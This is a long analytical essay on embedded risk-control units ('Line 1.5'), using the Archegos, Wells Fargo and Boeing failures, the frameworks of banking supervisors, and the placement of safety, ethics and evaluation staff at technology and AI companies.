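| Checked figures for breaches of the crash limit | Weekly reports of its own | Once a month, with rough figures twice a week from 2020 |
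| The client's total wealth | Only within a broad range | Yes |
| The client's spare cash and holdings at other banks | No, unless the client chose to share them | What the client disclosed |
| The bank's credit rating of the client | Only "high", "medium" or "low" | Yes |

The bank kept some information from the embedded team because its analysts worked closely with traders. They might have let slip what a client owned elsewhere, and the traders could have profited from knowing. The independent team worked at a distance from the traders and could safely hold this information, but it could not always share it with the embedded team, even though the embedded team could tell it anything.

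The gaps don't excuse the teams' later failure to report a risk they knew about. Archegos told the credit team several times that its holdings at other brokers resembled those at Credit Suisse, and the embedded team also knew this by mid-February 2021. Both teams then knew the most important fact, that several banks might have to sell the same shares at once, but neither raised it at the next meeting of the committee that reviewed risky clients.

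### The independent team failed too

The credit analyst who covered Archegos saw the problem early and asked repeatedly for higher margin. In July 2020 Archegos's loss in the crash test had reached $828 million, against a limit of $250 million. In August its potential exposure reached $528 million, against a limit of $20 million. On 3 September the analyst complained to his supervisor that the embedded team was "run by a salesperson learning the role", and that the people he trusted to push back had left. His supervisor agreed that the team was not managing the risk properly.

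More senior people in the independent function were less insistent. The head of the embedded team suggested measuring Archegos against a milder test, in which shares in developed markets fell by 20% instead of 30%. The credit team accepted, although Archegos was over the limit even on this test. In early 2021 the credit team lowered Archegos's rating and at the same time raised both of its limits. It asked for another $1 billion of margin, but the business replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business", and the bank settled for $500 million.

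The new client committee, which the investment bank's chief risk officer co-chaired, discussed Archegos in September 2020 but set no deadlines. It next discussed Archegos on 8 March 2021, when it decided to ask for $250 million if talks about better margin rules had made no progress by the middle of the following week. The bank never collected the money. Between 11 and 19 March, both risk teams approved paying Archegos $2.4 billion in gains on its swaps. The bank owed this money, but it did not use its contractual right to demand more margin at three days' notice. The head of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer recalled first hearing of Archegos on 24 March, when it was about to default.

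Supervisors later reached similar conclusions. The *Final Notice* (2023) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the British bank supervisor, found that the first-line risk team had failed to challenge the business effectively and that the second line in Britain had not taken enough ownership of the risk. The Authority fined Credit Suisse's British subsidiaries £87 million. The Federal Reserve (2023) fined UBS, which had by then bought Credit Suisse, $268.5 million and said that Credit Suisse had managed the risk badly "despite repeated warnings".

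The British notice relies on the bank's report for some of its facts, so it is only partly independent confirmation. It adds details about how the second line worked. In October 2020, for example, credit staff in Britain listed the arguments for and against temporarily raising a limit to accommodate Archegos. There is no evidence that the arguments against reached the senior risk managers, who approved the increase the same day.

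The two accounts are harder to reconcile on the potential exposure figures, which both teams largely disregarded after the model changed in January 2020. The Prudential Regulation Authority considered their doubts unwarranted because the bank confirmed in February 2021 that the model was accurate. But Credit Suisse's report notes that the model put the exposure near zero three weeks before the default. The staff seem to have been wrong to ignore the large breaches of 2020, and they would also have been wrong to relax when the figure fell.

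*Archegos revisited*, a Risk.net article, reports that some former executives dispute parts of the bank's account. According to an editor's note on the article, the supervisors placed responsibility for managing the Archegos trades with staff in New York, not the London team.

### What reached Wells Fargo's board

Credit Suisse's risk team passed on its warnings, but managers failed to act on them. At Wells Fargo, much of the important information never left the business unit.

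The bank's retail arm, the Community Bank, set its branches sales goals that generally called for significant growth each year. Staff who missed the goals risked their jobs, and thousands committed misconduct such as opening accounts without the customer's permission. The Community Bank's group risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, had a solid line to its head, Carrie Tolstedt, and a dotted line to the corporate risk function. (Commonwealth Bank's business-unit risk officers had the two lines the other way round.) The dotted line entitled the corporate chief risk officer to hear about problems in the branches, but he depended heavily on Russ Anderson, Tolstedt's subordinate, to tell him.

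Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by the bank's independent directors, describes a business head, Tolstedt, who disliked challenge and bad news. Even senior colleagues were often afraid to disagree with her. The directors found that she and her risk officer failed to escalate the problem of sales misconduct and worked to stop others escalating it, partly by withholding from the board the number of employees dismissed for such misconduct. The board first treated sales practices as a noteworthy risk in 2014. It did not learn until September 2016, through the bank's settlements with the authorities, that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people.

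The directors thought the two had probably wanted the freedom to fix the problem their own way, and had not meant to encourage misconduct. That motive is probably more common than wanting a cover-up. A control specialist who gives the payments manager another month to repair a fault makes the same kind of choice on a small scale.

The dotted line doesn't explain the whole failure. The corporate risk, legal and audit functions didn't report to Tolstedt, but they deferred to business heads, whom the bank encouraged to run a unit "like you own it". They also handled complaints one at a time and so missed a pattern that was visible in ordinary sales data. In 2005 customers put money into about 90% of new checking and savings accounts. By 2012 the figure was below 80%, which suggests that more people were getting accounts they didn't want. Consultants found this for the investigation, but an analyst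 at head office could probably have found it years earlier, whoever the group risk officer reported to.

The directors also had a stake in the findings, because one question was whether the board itself should have known. Their report criticises the chief executive, John Stumpf, for acting too slowly, but its finding that managers withheld information makes the directors look less at fault.

### The case against the risk officer

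Wells Fargo dismissed Russ Anderson in February 2017. In January 2020 the bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), brought charges against her and sought a $5 million penalty and a ban from banking. After a 38-day hearing, an administrative judge recommended in December 2022 that she pay $10 million.

The acting comptroller agreed on 14 January 2025 and also banned her from the industry. The OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* found that between 2013 and 2016 she had withheld information from the regulator's examiners or misled them, and had failed to challenge the sales goals credibly, put effective controls in place, or escalate obvious risks. The OCC thus held an embedded risk officer personally responsible for challenging the executive she worked for.

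The OCC penalised two of the bank's audit executives the same day. According to the OCC (2025), one had failed to stay professionally independent of the Community Bank. If that was right, even internal audit, the third line, had grown too close to the business.

Russ Anderson appealed, but the two sides settled on 22 October 2025, and no court ever ruled on the findings. A consent order replaced the January orders and she agreed to drop her appeal, according to Orrick's *OCC settles with former bank officer and drops $10M civil penalty* (2025). She paid no fine. The ban also ended, although she must show the order to the president or chief executive of any bank she works for, according to American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*. The regulator's list of enforcement actions for November 2025 records the outcome as a personal cease-and-desist order. The *Stipulation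 of Dismissal Anderson v. Office of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) prevents her from bringing the appeal again and leaves each side to pay its own costs for it.

In an interview with American Banker, Russ Anderson denied that Wells Fargo was unusual. She argued that every bank is a sales organisation and that 5,300 dismissals over five years at 6,000 branches came to less than one per branch per year. Her arithmetic is correct, since the rate is about one per branch every six years, but the figure includes only people the bank caught, and executives had taken steps that reduced the number it flagged. She also said that the OCC had paid little attention to sales misconduct until Los Angeles sued the bank in May 2015. Her lawyers called the hearing unfair and said the regulator's case never had merit.

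The OCC maintains that its actions were "warranted and fully supported" and says millions of dollars of Russ Anderson's pay were clawed back. The judge, who has since retired, speculated that the agency had settled because it didn't expect appeal courts to support it. The two audit executives settled for a total of $150,000, after the acting comptroller ordered them to pay $8.5 million. None of this establishes whether the findings against Russ Anderson were true. The directors' separate findings from 2017 still stand, but no court has tested them.

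Personal penalties could in principle make embedded staff braver by giving them something to fear besides their boss. This case offers only weak support for that idea. A risk officer deciding whether to contradict her boss knows he can cut her bonus at the end of the year, whereas the regulator took five years to get from charge to order, and most of the punishment was undone nine months later. Still, other risk officers will also have noticed that Russ Anderson lost her job and spent years fearing bankruptcy.

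### Boeing's certification staff

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing paid the employees who judged, for the FAA, whether the company's designs met the rules. From 2009 Boeing also appointed and managed them, whereas under the older system such engineers had dealt with the FAA more directly.

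Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down. The US House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, a result he judged catastrophic. Four Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about the test, and the committee found that none of them told the regulator.

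The committee also obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the certification staff who replied, 39% had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing ran the survey two years before the first crash, so hindsight can't have affected the answers, and did not limit it to the 737 MAX. That makes it better evidence of everyday conditions than anything the investigators learned afterwards, though it doesn't show how often staff gave in to the pressure.

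Congress let manufacturers' own staff keep doing the checks but gave the FAA more control over those staff. A December 2020 law requires the FAA to approve each person a manufacturer appoints to this work, gives those people FAA advisers to consult, and provides for fines on supervisors who interfere with them. Boeing also reorganised how it manages these staff. In February 2024, an expert panel set up under the law found that the reorganisation had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but warned that managers could still retaliate through pay and through the rankings used to decide whom to lay off first.

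### Four causes, and how to tell them apart

The embedded staff in all of these cases reported to the business, and all of the cases ended badly. The details suggest that the reporting line alone does not explain the failures.

| | Credit Suisse: team in the business | Credit Suisse: independent team | Wells Fargo: group risk officer | Boeing: certification staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
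| Whom did they work for? | Head of Prime Services | The risk function | Head of the Community Bank | Boeing |
| Did they know of the problem? | Yes | Yes | She knew or should have known, the OCC found; she denied its charges | Some did |
| Where did the warning stop? | With its own head and the division's managers | With senior risk managers and the client committee | Inside the Community Bank, the directors found | Inside Boeing |
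| What changed afterwards? | The bank strengthened in-business risk | The bank added staff and better data | The bank sped up centralisation of its control functions | The regulator approves each appointment |

The reporting line explains more of the failure at Wells Fargo, where the board lacked a basic number and the person who could have supplied it worked for the executive it would embarrass. It explains less at Credit Suisse, where the independent team had a different boss, saw the same breaches and still gave way. Its managers worried about losing the client almost as much as the traders did. At one point the credit team itself argued for a higher limit because a sudden demand for margin might damage the relationship.

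Skill mattered at Credit Suisse, but it can't fully explain the failure there either. The bank dropped one safeguard on Archegos's share loans in 2017 and cut the margin on its swaps in 2019, when the risk team still had its experienced head. In 2020 and 2021 the junior analysts in both teams understood the danger but lacked the standing to make anyone act on it. Choosing a salesman to lead the embedded team did most damage here, because he was the only person in that team the co-heads might have listened to. The business appointed him, so the choice was also partly an effect of the reporting line.

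Workload is the weakest of the explanations for Archegos. The embedded analyst had been covering about 100 clients since 2015, so his load can't account for what changed in 2020, and the team had been giving Archegos special weekly attention since 2017. Overwork better explains why other problems were left unresolved. In October 2020 the bank's auditors reported 1,004 open breaches of credit limits in the investment bank's trading business, so many that it would be hard for anyone to treat one of them as urgent. The 824 caused by market movements had been open for 100 days on average.

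The clearest cause the two banks share is senior inaction. Credit Suisse's managers received the client's name every week for more than a year. Wells Fargo's chief executive moved slowly even though he knew that the board's lead independent director, among others, doubted whether Tolstedt should stay in her post. A better reporting line would have helped little at Credit Suisse unless the warnings had reached someone willing to lose a client.

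The banks drew different lessons. Credit Suisse kept specialists inside the business, created a more senior risk post there and began reviving the lapsed committee. Wells Fargo, whose problem was that information stayed in the business, moved control staff towards the centre. Credit Suisse also changed its margin rules. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, it had moved four Prime Services clients to margin that adjusts with the market before Archegos defaulted, and 195 afterwards. That change probably did more to protect the bank than any new reporting line could, because margin now rises without anyone having to argue for an increase.

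### The disasters that didn't happen

Investigations cover losses that happened, so they leave out the ones that embedded staff prevented. If an embedded specialist informally talks a trader out of a bad deal, there may be no record of it, and the bank can't know what the deal would have cost.

In an invented example, 100 businesses with embedded risk teams and 100 without them each face one serious danger. The embedded teams stop 95 of these dangers, and the other businesses stop 85. Investigators then write 20 reports, five of which describe embedded staff who saw a problem and failed to prevent it. Embedding cut the number of disasters by two-thirds, but a reader of those five reports would think it doesn't work. If the numbers were reversed, embedding would triple the number of disasters, and the reader would see 15 such reports, each describing much the same failure. The reader can't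 tell whether embedding helped or hurt without knowing how many dangers the teams stopped.

The weekly updates look damning because we know how Archegos ended. Credit Suisse's risk team issued roughly 70 of them between November 2019 and March 2021, and each also listed three to five other clients. Most of those clients presumably never cost the bank much. A manager who had cut off every client on the list would have avoided the Archegos loss but also given up a good deal of harmless business.

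A single investigated failure can disprove a universal claim. Archegos, for example, disproves the claim that an independent second line will catch whatever the first line misses. Investigations can also show how a warning gets lost, down to the email that a trader forgot to forward, but they can't show how often that happens.

Successes are much harder to find in the record. The clearest one at Credit Suisse was a small one in 2018, when the embedded team, under its previous head, asked Archegos for more margin and got $20 million. In his complaint of September 2020, the credit analyst also wrote that he no longer considered the embedded team "the best first line of defense function", which implies that he once had. He worked for the team that oversaw it and had no obvious reason to flatter it, so this is decent evidence that people who reported to the business had once been willing to stand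 up to it. But it is one man's opinion, and he doesn't describe a particular deal that they stopped.

The embedded risk managers at JP Morgan's private bank are a better-documented example of staff who changed trades, but the portfolio managers there mostly welcomed their advice. None of the three failures includes a clear case of an embedded specialist who blocked something profitable over a determined boss's objections and turned out to be right.

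Comparing how Archegos's brokers organised their risk staff might provide a fairer test, because the client and the week of the crash were the same for all of them. In April 2020, Archegos had at least six brokers besides Credit Suisse, and it told Credit Suisse that it held similar positions with them. Credit Suisse's credit team learned that the others charged higher margins and adjusted them as prices moved. Banks lost about $10 billion on Archegos in total, and Credit Suisse bore more than half of it. The comparison would have to include the brokers that lost little or nothing, whose risk staff have attracted far less attention.

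## What do supervisors and standard-setters say about these units?

The main rules on how banks govern risk neither require nor forbid a Line 1.5 unit. Supervisors focus on the independent risk function, especially on who oversees, pays and can dismiss its head. A bank may have a control unit that reports to the head of mortgages, but that unit doesn't meet the conditions for independence, so the bank still needs a separate second line.

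### The international standards

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, writes standards that its members put into their own rules. Its 2011 principles on operational risk relied on the three lines model. In the 2021 revision, the Committee said that business units, as the first line, should assess their operational risks, check how well their controls work, and report losses, weak controls and any shortage of staff or tools.

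These duties are nearly the same as the mortgage control unit's, but the Committee gave them to business managers and left banks to decide whether specialists should help.

The Committee's 2015 principles on corporate governance deal more with the second line. The Committee accepted that risk managers often work closely with business units, but wanted the risk function to be independent of those units and not to be involved in earning revenue. A risk officer who sits with the mortgage team and works for the chief risk officer fits this description, but a control specialist whose bonus is decided by the head of mortgages does not.

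The Institute of Internal Auditors was less strict in its 2020 model, which it replaced in July 2026. An organisation could blend or separate first-line and second-line roles, and give some second-line work to specialists, as long as the first line remained responsible for managing risk. Only internal audit had to be independent of management. Under this model, the mortgage control unit is one way of dividing up management's work. But the Institute is a professional body, so a bank that used the model to justify merging its risk function into its businesses would still have to satisfy its supervisor.

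### Which side of the line in America?

The United States has some of the most detailed rules. In September 2014 the OCC (2014) adopted "heightened standards" for national banks with at least $50 billion in assets. It issued them as guidelines rather than regulations, which gave it more discretion over enforcement. The OCC must demand a corrective plan when a bank breaches a regulation of this kind, but it can decide whether to demand one when a bank falls short of a guideline. If it does and the bank fails to submit or follow an acceptable plan, the OCC can issue an order and enforce it in court.

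The OCC's first draft, from January 2014, put most support staff in the front line, including lawyers and human resources. Banks objected that such teams don't create or own risks. One commenter suggested that support staff should count as front line if the business paid them and they reported to it. That test would have settled whether most Line 1.5 units were front line, but the OCC chose a definition based mainly on what a unit does.

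Under the final standards, printed in OCC (2023), a front line unit must be accountable for a risk. It must also earn revenue or reduce expenses, support the delivery of products to customers, or provide technology services. The definition can apply to part of a department. A finance department, for example, is front line when it runs a cost-cutting programme, because careless cuts can weaken controls, but not when it checks whether businesses follow the bank's accounting procedures.

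Independent risk management is responsible for the bank's aggregate risks, and no front line executive may oversee it. The mortgage control unit meets neither condition, because it monitors the risks of only one business and the head of that business oversees it. A secondary reporting line to the chief risk officer would not change this.

The unit is less obviously front line, because its specialists neither answer for the mortgage risks nor deliver mortgages. The simplest reading is that it is part of the front line unit under the head of mortgages. The closest the OCC comes to recognising Line 1.5 is a provision that would apply if the bank moved the specialists to a shared control office. It allows a front line unit to do its risk work alone or "in conjunction with another organizational unit" whose purpose is to assist it.

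The OCC said that the assisting unit can't be independent risk management. It also said that, in its experience, banks whose business leaders felt accountable for their risks came through the 2008 crisis better than banks that had shared accountability among several units, though it gave no figures. It told banks that use assisting units to keep reinforcing the business's own accountability.

Banks must have a loan review programme to recheck the quality of their lending. The OCC lets the loan review team report to the second or third line, but not to the executive who oversees individual lending decisions. The mortgage control unit can still retest loan files as one of its regular jobs, but the bank can't count this as its loan review if the unit works for that executive.

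The classification also affects whether the board hears about disagreements over risk. Independent risk staff should tell the chief executive and the board about significant disagreements with a business about its risks. The OCC's list of front line duties includes no equivalent duty. If the control unit thinks fraud risk is high and the head of mortgages thinks it is low, the business can submit her opinion as its assessment. The board may hear about the disagreement only if someone in the risk function finds out and agrees with the control unit.

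These standards applied to Wells Fargo's main bank from November 2014, nearly two years before its board learned how many people the bank had dismissed for sales misconduct. Even with unrestricted access to the board, a head of risk can't report information that the business has withheld.

### A threshold of $700 billion?

The OCC has since proposed, in the Federal Register (2025) of 30 December, to raise the asset threshold for these detailed rules from $50 billion to $700 billion. This would reduce the number of covered banks from 38 to 8, or from 31 to 5 if banks with the same owner are counted once. The OCC had initially considered $500 billion. It argued that such prescriptive standards may be justified only for the largest and most complex banks, and that examiners of other banks should concentrate on risks that could seriously harm a bank's finances. It could still apply the standards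 to a smaller bank in extraordinary circumstances.

The proposal did not mention Line 1.5, but some of the OCC's questions to the public are relevant to it. The OCC asked whether to give banks more freedom in dividing work among the three lines, and whether to exclude more kinds of unit from the front line. It also asked whether boards should be able to challenge management by relying on risk reports from front line units, as well as those from risk management and internal audit.

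If the OCC allowed that, the board could give more weight to a control unit's findings. But the board might then base its challenge on a report that the head of mortgages had edited.

The OCC also asked whether to rescind the standards, and the Financial Services Forum later urged it to do so. By 13 November 2026 the OCC (2026) had issued no bulletin announcing a final decision, so the threshold was still $50 billion.

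The OCC had moved faster on related rules. In April it rescinded its guidelines on recovery planning, which covers how a large bank would restore itself after severe stress (OCC, 2026). In August it joined the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, in adopting new standards for examiners. According to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*, the standards direct examiners towards material financial risks and away from concerns about process and documentation.

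Raising the threshold could make control units larger or smaller. Banks below it could move more risk work into their businesses with less fear of objections from the OCC, which might expand the units, but they would also need fewer people to prepare evidence for examiners. Most of these banks would still need a second line, because the Federal Reserve separately requires large bank holding companies to have a chief risk officer who reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee.

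### What became of the 2018 proposal?

In January 2018 the Federal Reserve proposed guidance on how large firms should manage their business lines. Its existing guidance had dealt almost entirely with boards and senior managers. Under the proposal, the head of each business would have to manage its risks in line with the firm's strategy and tolerance for risk.

The Fed defined a business line to include its "associated operations and support", so a control unit that supported the mortgage business would probably have counted as part of that business. The Fed has never officially endorsed the three lines model, though its examiners use the idea, according to *Fed's risk proposal puts banks on the defensive*. The Fed could make business heads responsible for risk without saying whether their control staff belonged to Line 1, 1B or 1.5.

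Richard Cech, an examiner at the New York Fed, welcomed the change at a conference that March. Speaking for himself, not the Fed, he said supervisors had been "loading everything onto the board" ten years earlier, and that the new proposal was more realistic about how people in organisations behave. Banks were less pleased, partly because they expected to have to report the same risks twice.

The Fed appears never to have issued a final version. It did finish its guidance on boards, in February 2021. Its rating system for large firms, adopted in late 2018, covers the management of business lines as well as independent risk management, so examiners can still criticise a business head for managing risk badly. But banks never got the detailed guidance on what the Fed expects of business heads.

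### Australia, Europe and Britain

Australia's regulator, APRA, gives banks more choice. Its guide *CPG 220 Risk Management* (2018), which is not itself enforceable, treats the three lines as one acceptable model and lets banks use another if it achieves similar results. Business managers, the first line, own their risks and cannot give up that responsibility. The second line is functionally independent of them and has access to the board's committees, and APRA describes no line between the first and second.

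The guide does offer some support to specialists inside a business. APRA expects the first line to escalate relevant information to senior managers, the second line or, if necessary, the board. Although her boss will still appraise her performance, an Australian control specialist can cite that passage if she takes a concern over her boss's head.

Commonwealth Bank and ANZ both gave such units a role in the remedial work they had promised APRA, so APRA evidently doesn't think control specialists prevent a bank from making business managers responsible for risk.

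European rules separate the lines more sharply. Under the European Banking Authority's 2021 guidelines on internal governance, a control function is independent only if its staff do none of the work they check and belong to a separate part of the organisation. Their pay can't depend on how well that work performs, and the head of the function can't report to the manager responsible for that work. The mortgage control unit clearly fails the condition on reporting, and probably the one on separation too.

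The Authority allows a large bank to create a dedicated risk function for each major business line, as long as a central function keeps an overall view. This lets a bank have risk specialists who know the mortgage business well but don't work for the head of that business. The European Central Bank, which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, published a guide on governance and risk culture in May 2025. The guide sets out supervisory expectations and examples of good practice but creates no new binding rules.

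The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's criticism of Credit Suisse over Archegos shows that a supervisor may count a risk team inside the business as first line and still expect it to challenge the business. A British bank would therefore be unwise to assume that only the second line has to do so.

### Speed against independence

Supervisors are "still divided" over the 1.5 line, according to *Risk management overhauls juggle speed and independence*. FMSB observes that regulators generally accept the three lines but give little direction on the boundaries between them, so two examiners could reasonably judge the same control unit differently.

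The best argument for these units is that a specialist inside the business can act before a problem grows. FMSB thinks firms do better by bringing in different perspectives from across the lines early than by relying on late challenge. Suppose the mortgage business is designing a loan for self-employed borrowers. The designers can easily change the income check if a control specialist objects to it in the first week, but if the risk function objects a week before launch, the sales team will have customers waiting and will resist the change.

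Critics reply that the specialist's speed helps little if she reports only what her boss wants to hear. Cech told the 2018 conference that reporting lines can be extremely important for how candid people are. FMSB is enthusiastic about early involvement but warns that splitting the lines can "dilute or fragment responsibility". Its warning is more persuasive because FMSB is led by the industry, and some of the larger firms in its market have built these units.

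The benefit of a control specialist depends on what the bank does with its second line, as a rough calculation shows. If the risk function checks once a month that clerks are phoning solicitors, a new fault goes unnoticed for about 15 days on average. A control specialist would notice it immediately. But if the bank stops the monthly checks and relies on her, any fault she keeps quiet about lasts until the annual audit, about 180 days on average. The average delay is then shorter than 15 days only if she keeps quiet about fewer than one fault in twelve.

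If the bank keeps the monthly checks, it still takes about 15 days to discover a fault that she conceals, as it would have without her, and it learns sooner of every fault she reports. This assumes that each check catches the fault and that the risk function doesn't become less careful because the unit exists. The bank also has to pay for both teams, and the head of mortgages may still leave risk to the specialists.

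The case for Line 1.5 is therefore much stronger when the unit adds to the second line than when it replaces that line. This supports the OCC's rule that an assisting unit can't be independent risk management. Supervisors should be suspicious of a bank that expands a control unit while cutting back its independent checks, but they don't need to suspect every such unit.

Rules that protect the second line do little for control specialists in business units. The table shows the protections that the main texts provide for independent risk functions and, in most cases, for their heads. The head of a Line 1.5 unit has these protections only if the bank chooses to extend them. A bank could start with the mediated pay process that FMSB suggests.

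| Text | Reporting line | Appointment and removal | Pay | Board access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basel Committee's 2015 governance principles | Independent of business units | Board or its risk committee approves | Board or its risk committee approves | Direct |
| OCC heightened standards | One level below the chief executive; no front line executive oversees the function | Board or its risk committee approves | Board or its risk committee approves | Unrestricted |
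| Federal Reserve rules for large holding companies | To both the chief executive and the board's risk committee | The company must appoint a chief risk officer | Must be consistent with an objective assessment of risk | Reports directly to the risk committee |
| European Banking Authority's 2021 guidelines | Not to the manager of the activities under review | Board members who supervise management must approve removal | Not linked to the performance of those activities | Direct |
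| APRA guide CPG 220 | Functionally independent of the business | Left to APRA's other standards | Left to APRA's other standards | Access to the responsible board committees |

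## Where do technology and AI companies place their safety staff?

Bank supervisors' rules set out when a control unit counts as independent, but technology companies have mostly had no such rules. For more than twenty years they have moved security, privacy and ethics specialists between head office and product teams, usually for internal reasons. AI companies now face the same choice about where to place safety staff. Embedded safety staff work on safety within the team that builds the AI system, and usually report through that team.

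### Security, privacy and ethics

Microsoft made a security process compulsory for most of its products in 2004, after a run of damaging worms. A central security team gave each product team an adviser, called a "security buddy" inside the company, who stayed with the product from planning until a final security review. The adviser worked for the central team, so the role was second line by the four tests used earlier for banks, even if the adviser attended many of the product team's meetings. Other firms rely on "security champions", developers who take on security as well as their normal work. They are in Line 1A because they write the product's code.

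Privacy reviewers at Facebook, now Meta, got their authority from a regulator. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission fined the company $5 billion and required it to review the privacy risks of every new or changed product. The company also had to appoint compliance officers whom only an independent board committee could remove. Bank supervisors demand similar protection for chief risk officers.

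In May 2025 NPR, the American public broadcaster, reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk reviews. Previously, a product team generally had to wait for reviewers to approve a change. Under the new process, the team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still judge new or complex ones. But NPR reported that the company was considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

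The change gives product teams more responsibility for spotting risks. Suppose a company makes 1,000 product changes a year, of which 50 would worry a specialist. If product teams wrongly describe one in ten of those 50 as routine, five will reach users without specialist review. Reviewers would have missed some under the old system too, and they may judge 100 cases better than 1,000. But they can't question a change they never see, even if the compliance officers are protected from dismissal.

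Ethics teams have had less protection. Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 people in 2020. In October 2022, the company moved most of them into product groups, and in March 2023, it laid off the remaining seven or so. The newsletter Platformer reported that a Microsoft vice-president had told the team about intense pressure from senior executives to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. Microsoft kept its central Office of Responsible AI, which sets policy, and said it was still investing in responsible AI work.

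Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, moving most members to the group building generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said the move would bring them closer to the development of its main products, which is the usual argument for Line 1.5, but it also put them under managers responsible for shipping products.

Ali, Christin, Smart and Katila interviewed technology workers with this kind of job for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023). The workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, and to express their results in the metrics that determined other people's rewards. Frequent reorganisations also cut them off from colleagues whose help and knowledge they needed. They often took a personal risk when they raised a concern. Interviews like these can't show how common the problems are, but they suggest that a specialist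 who moves into a product team for better access may lose it at the next reorganisation.

### Three lines for an AI company

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) was the most detailed early proposal for using the banks' model. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, found that most large companies in other industries said they used the model. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% said their organizations had adopted it. Schuett found no sign of it in big technology companies' filings or AI labs' publications.

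In Schuett's scheme, the first line is the people who build AI. At a research lab, the lowest level of responsibility belongs to the research lead, the senior researcher in charge of a project, who is the equivalent of a bank's head of mortgages. Above the research lead are managers of wider research areas, and at the top is an executive such as the chief scientific officer. Schuett advised against splitting the top job between two executives, because each could assume that the other is dealing with a risk.

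The second line consists mainly of the risk management team and the legal and compliance team, with a chief risk officer accountable for the process. Lawyers who only write opinions are in the second line, but those responsible for compliance belong in the first. The third line is internal audit. Most big technology companies already had auditors but seldom had them examine AI's risks to society, while smaller labs usually had no auditors.

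Schuett was wary of using the obvious candidates for the second line, the technical safety, ethics, policy and governance teams. He thought that they could do the work but rarely saw themselves as responsible for risk management, and that companies should "arguably" avoid making them responsible for it. Yet he also lists the standard criticism that second-line staff often lack the skill to challenge the first line, and in an AI company much of that skill is in the technical safety teams. Without their help, a chief risk officer may have to accept whatever the research lead tells her about a model.

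Schuett also said he had found no good studies of whether the model reduces risk in any industry. He thought it would probably expose some risks that nobody was managing, and would give the board a source of information besides the executives it oversees.

Since then, the leading companies have written down many of the roles he described, though they seldom call them lines. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a non-profit that tests what advanced AI models can do, lists accountability through internal and external oversight among the features that AI companies' safety policies share. Microsoft said in its 2025 policy on advanced models that its internal auditors and board would oversee the policy. Law has also played a part. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, serves as its official safety framework under a California law and as its public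 summary under a European code.

### Who does what at three companies

OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind (Google's main AI laboratory) all employ alignment researchers, who study how to make models behave as their developers intend. They also employ evaluators, who test whether a model could, for example, help an amateur make a biological weapon. Safeguards staff build the filters and monitoring that stop customers misusing a product. Senior people or committees advise on whether a model is safe enough to release.

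The companies publish a lot about release decisions but much less about who hires, rates and pays safety staff. The table applies the four tests to what they have made public. Team names and reporting lines change often, and some entries date from 2024 or 2025.

| | Alignment researchers | Evaluators of dangerous capabilities | Product safeguards staff | Release advisers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
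| OpenAI | Researchers within its research organisation | Preparedness | Safety Systems | Safety Advisory Group |
| Anthropic | Alignment Science | Frontier Red Team | Safeguards | Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google DeepMind | AGI Safety and Alignment | Frontier Safety, a part of the same team | Gemini Safety | Responsibility and Safety Council; AGI Safety Council |
| Who appoints and pays the head? | Company managers; who decides pay is not public | Company managers; who decides pay is not public | Company managers; who decides pay is not public | Top executives; how the role affects pay is not public |
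| Does it run the activity? | Partly, when its methods go into training | No | Yes, it runs part of the product | The group or council doesn't, but its members may |
| Can it stop a decision? | No such power is public | Not alone, though its results can trigger stricter rules | It can block requests and users; power over a release is not public | Varies by company |
| Whom may it tell outside the unit? | Company reporting channels | Release advisers and company reporting channels | Release advisers and company reporting channels | The chief executive and, at OpenAI and Anthropic, the board |
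| Nearest equivalent | Line 1A or Line 1.5 | Line 1.5 | Mostly Line 1A | Second-line work, often by first-line leaders |

Alignment researchers are the hardest to place because many of them both help build models and check them, sometimes in the same month. A researcher who invents a training method that makes a model more honest is helping to build the model, as an underwriter helps to make a loan. When she looks for signs of deception in a model that colleagues have trained, she is checking their work, as the mortgage control unit checks loan files.

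The evaluators are closer to a standard Line 1.5 unit, because they test a model and other people decide what to do about the result. Companies place them differently. OpenAI created its Preparedness team at about the time it described its plans for a Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks (OpenAI, 2023). By December 2025, its job advertisements placed the team inside Safety Systems. Google DeepMind's safety researchers wrote in 2024 that Frontier Safety was part of their own team, so the people who test for danger and the people who research remedies had the same managers. Fortune reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's Frontier Red Team sat with its policy staff, which put it outside research but still under an executive of a company that earns its money by releasing models.

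Pay could weaken all of these arrangements. OpenAI's advertisement for a head of Preparedness offered $555,000 a year plus equity, and delaying a release could reduce the value of that equity. Banks also pay their chief risk officers partly in shares, but a bank's board has to approve how its chief risk officer is paid. The AI companies have published no equivalent rule for their evaluators.

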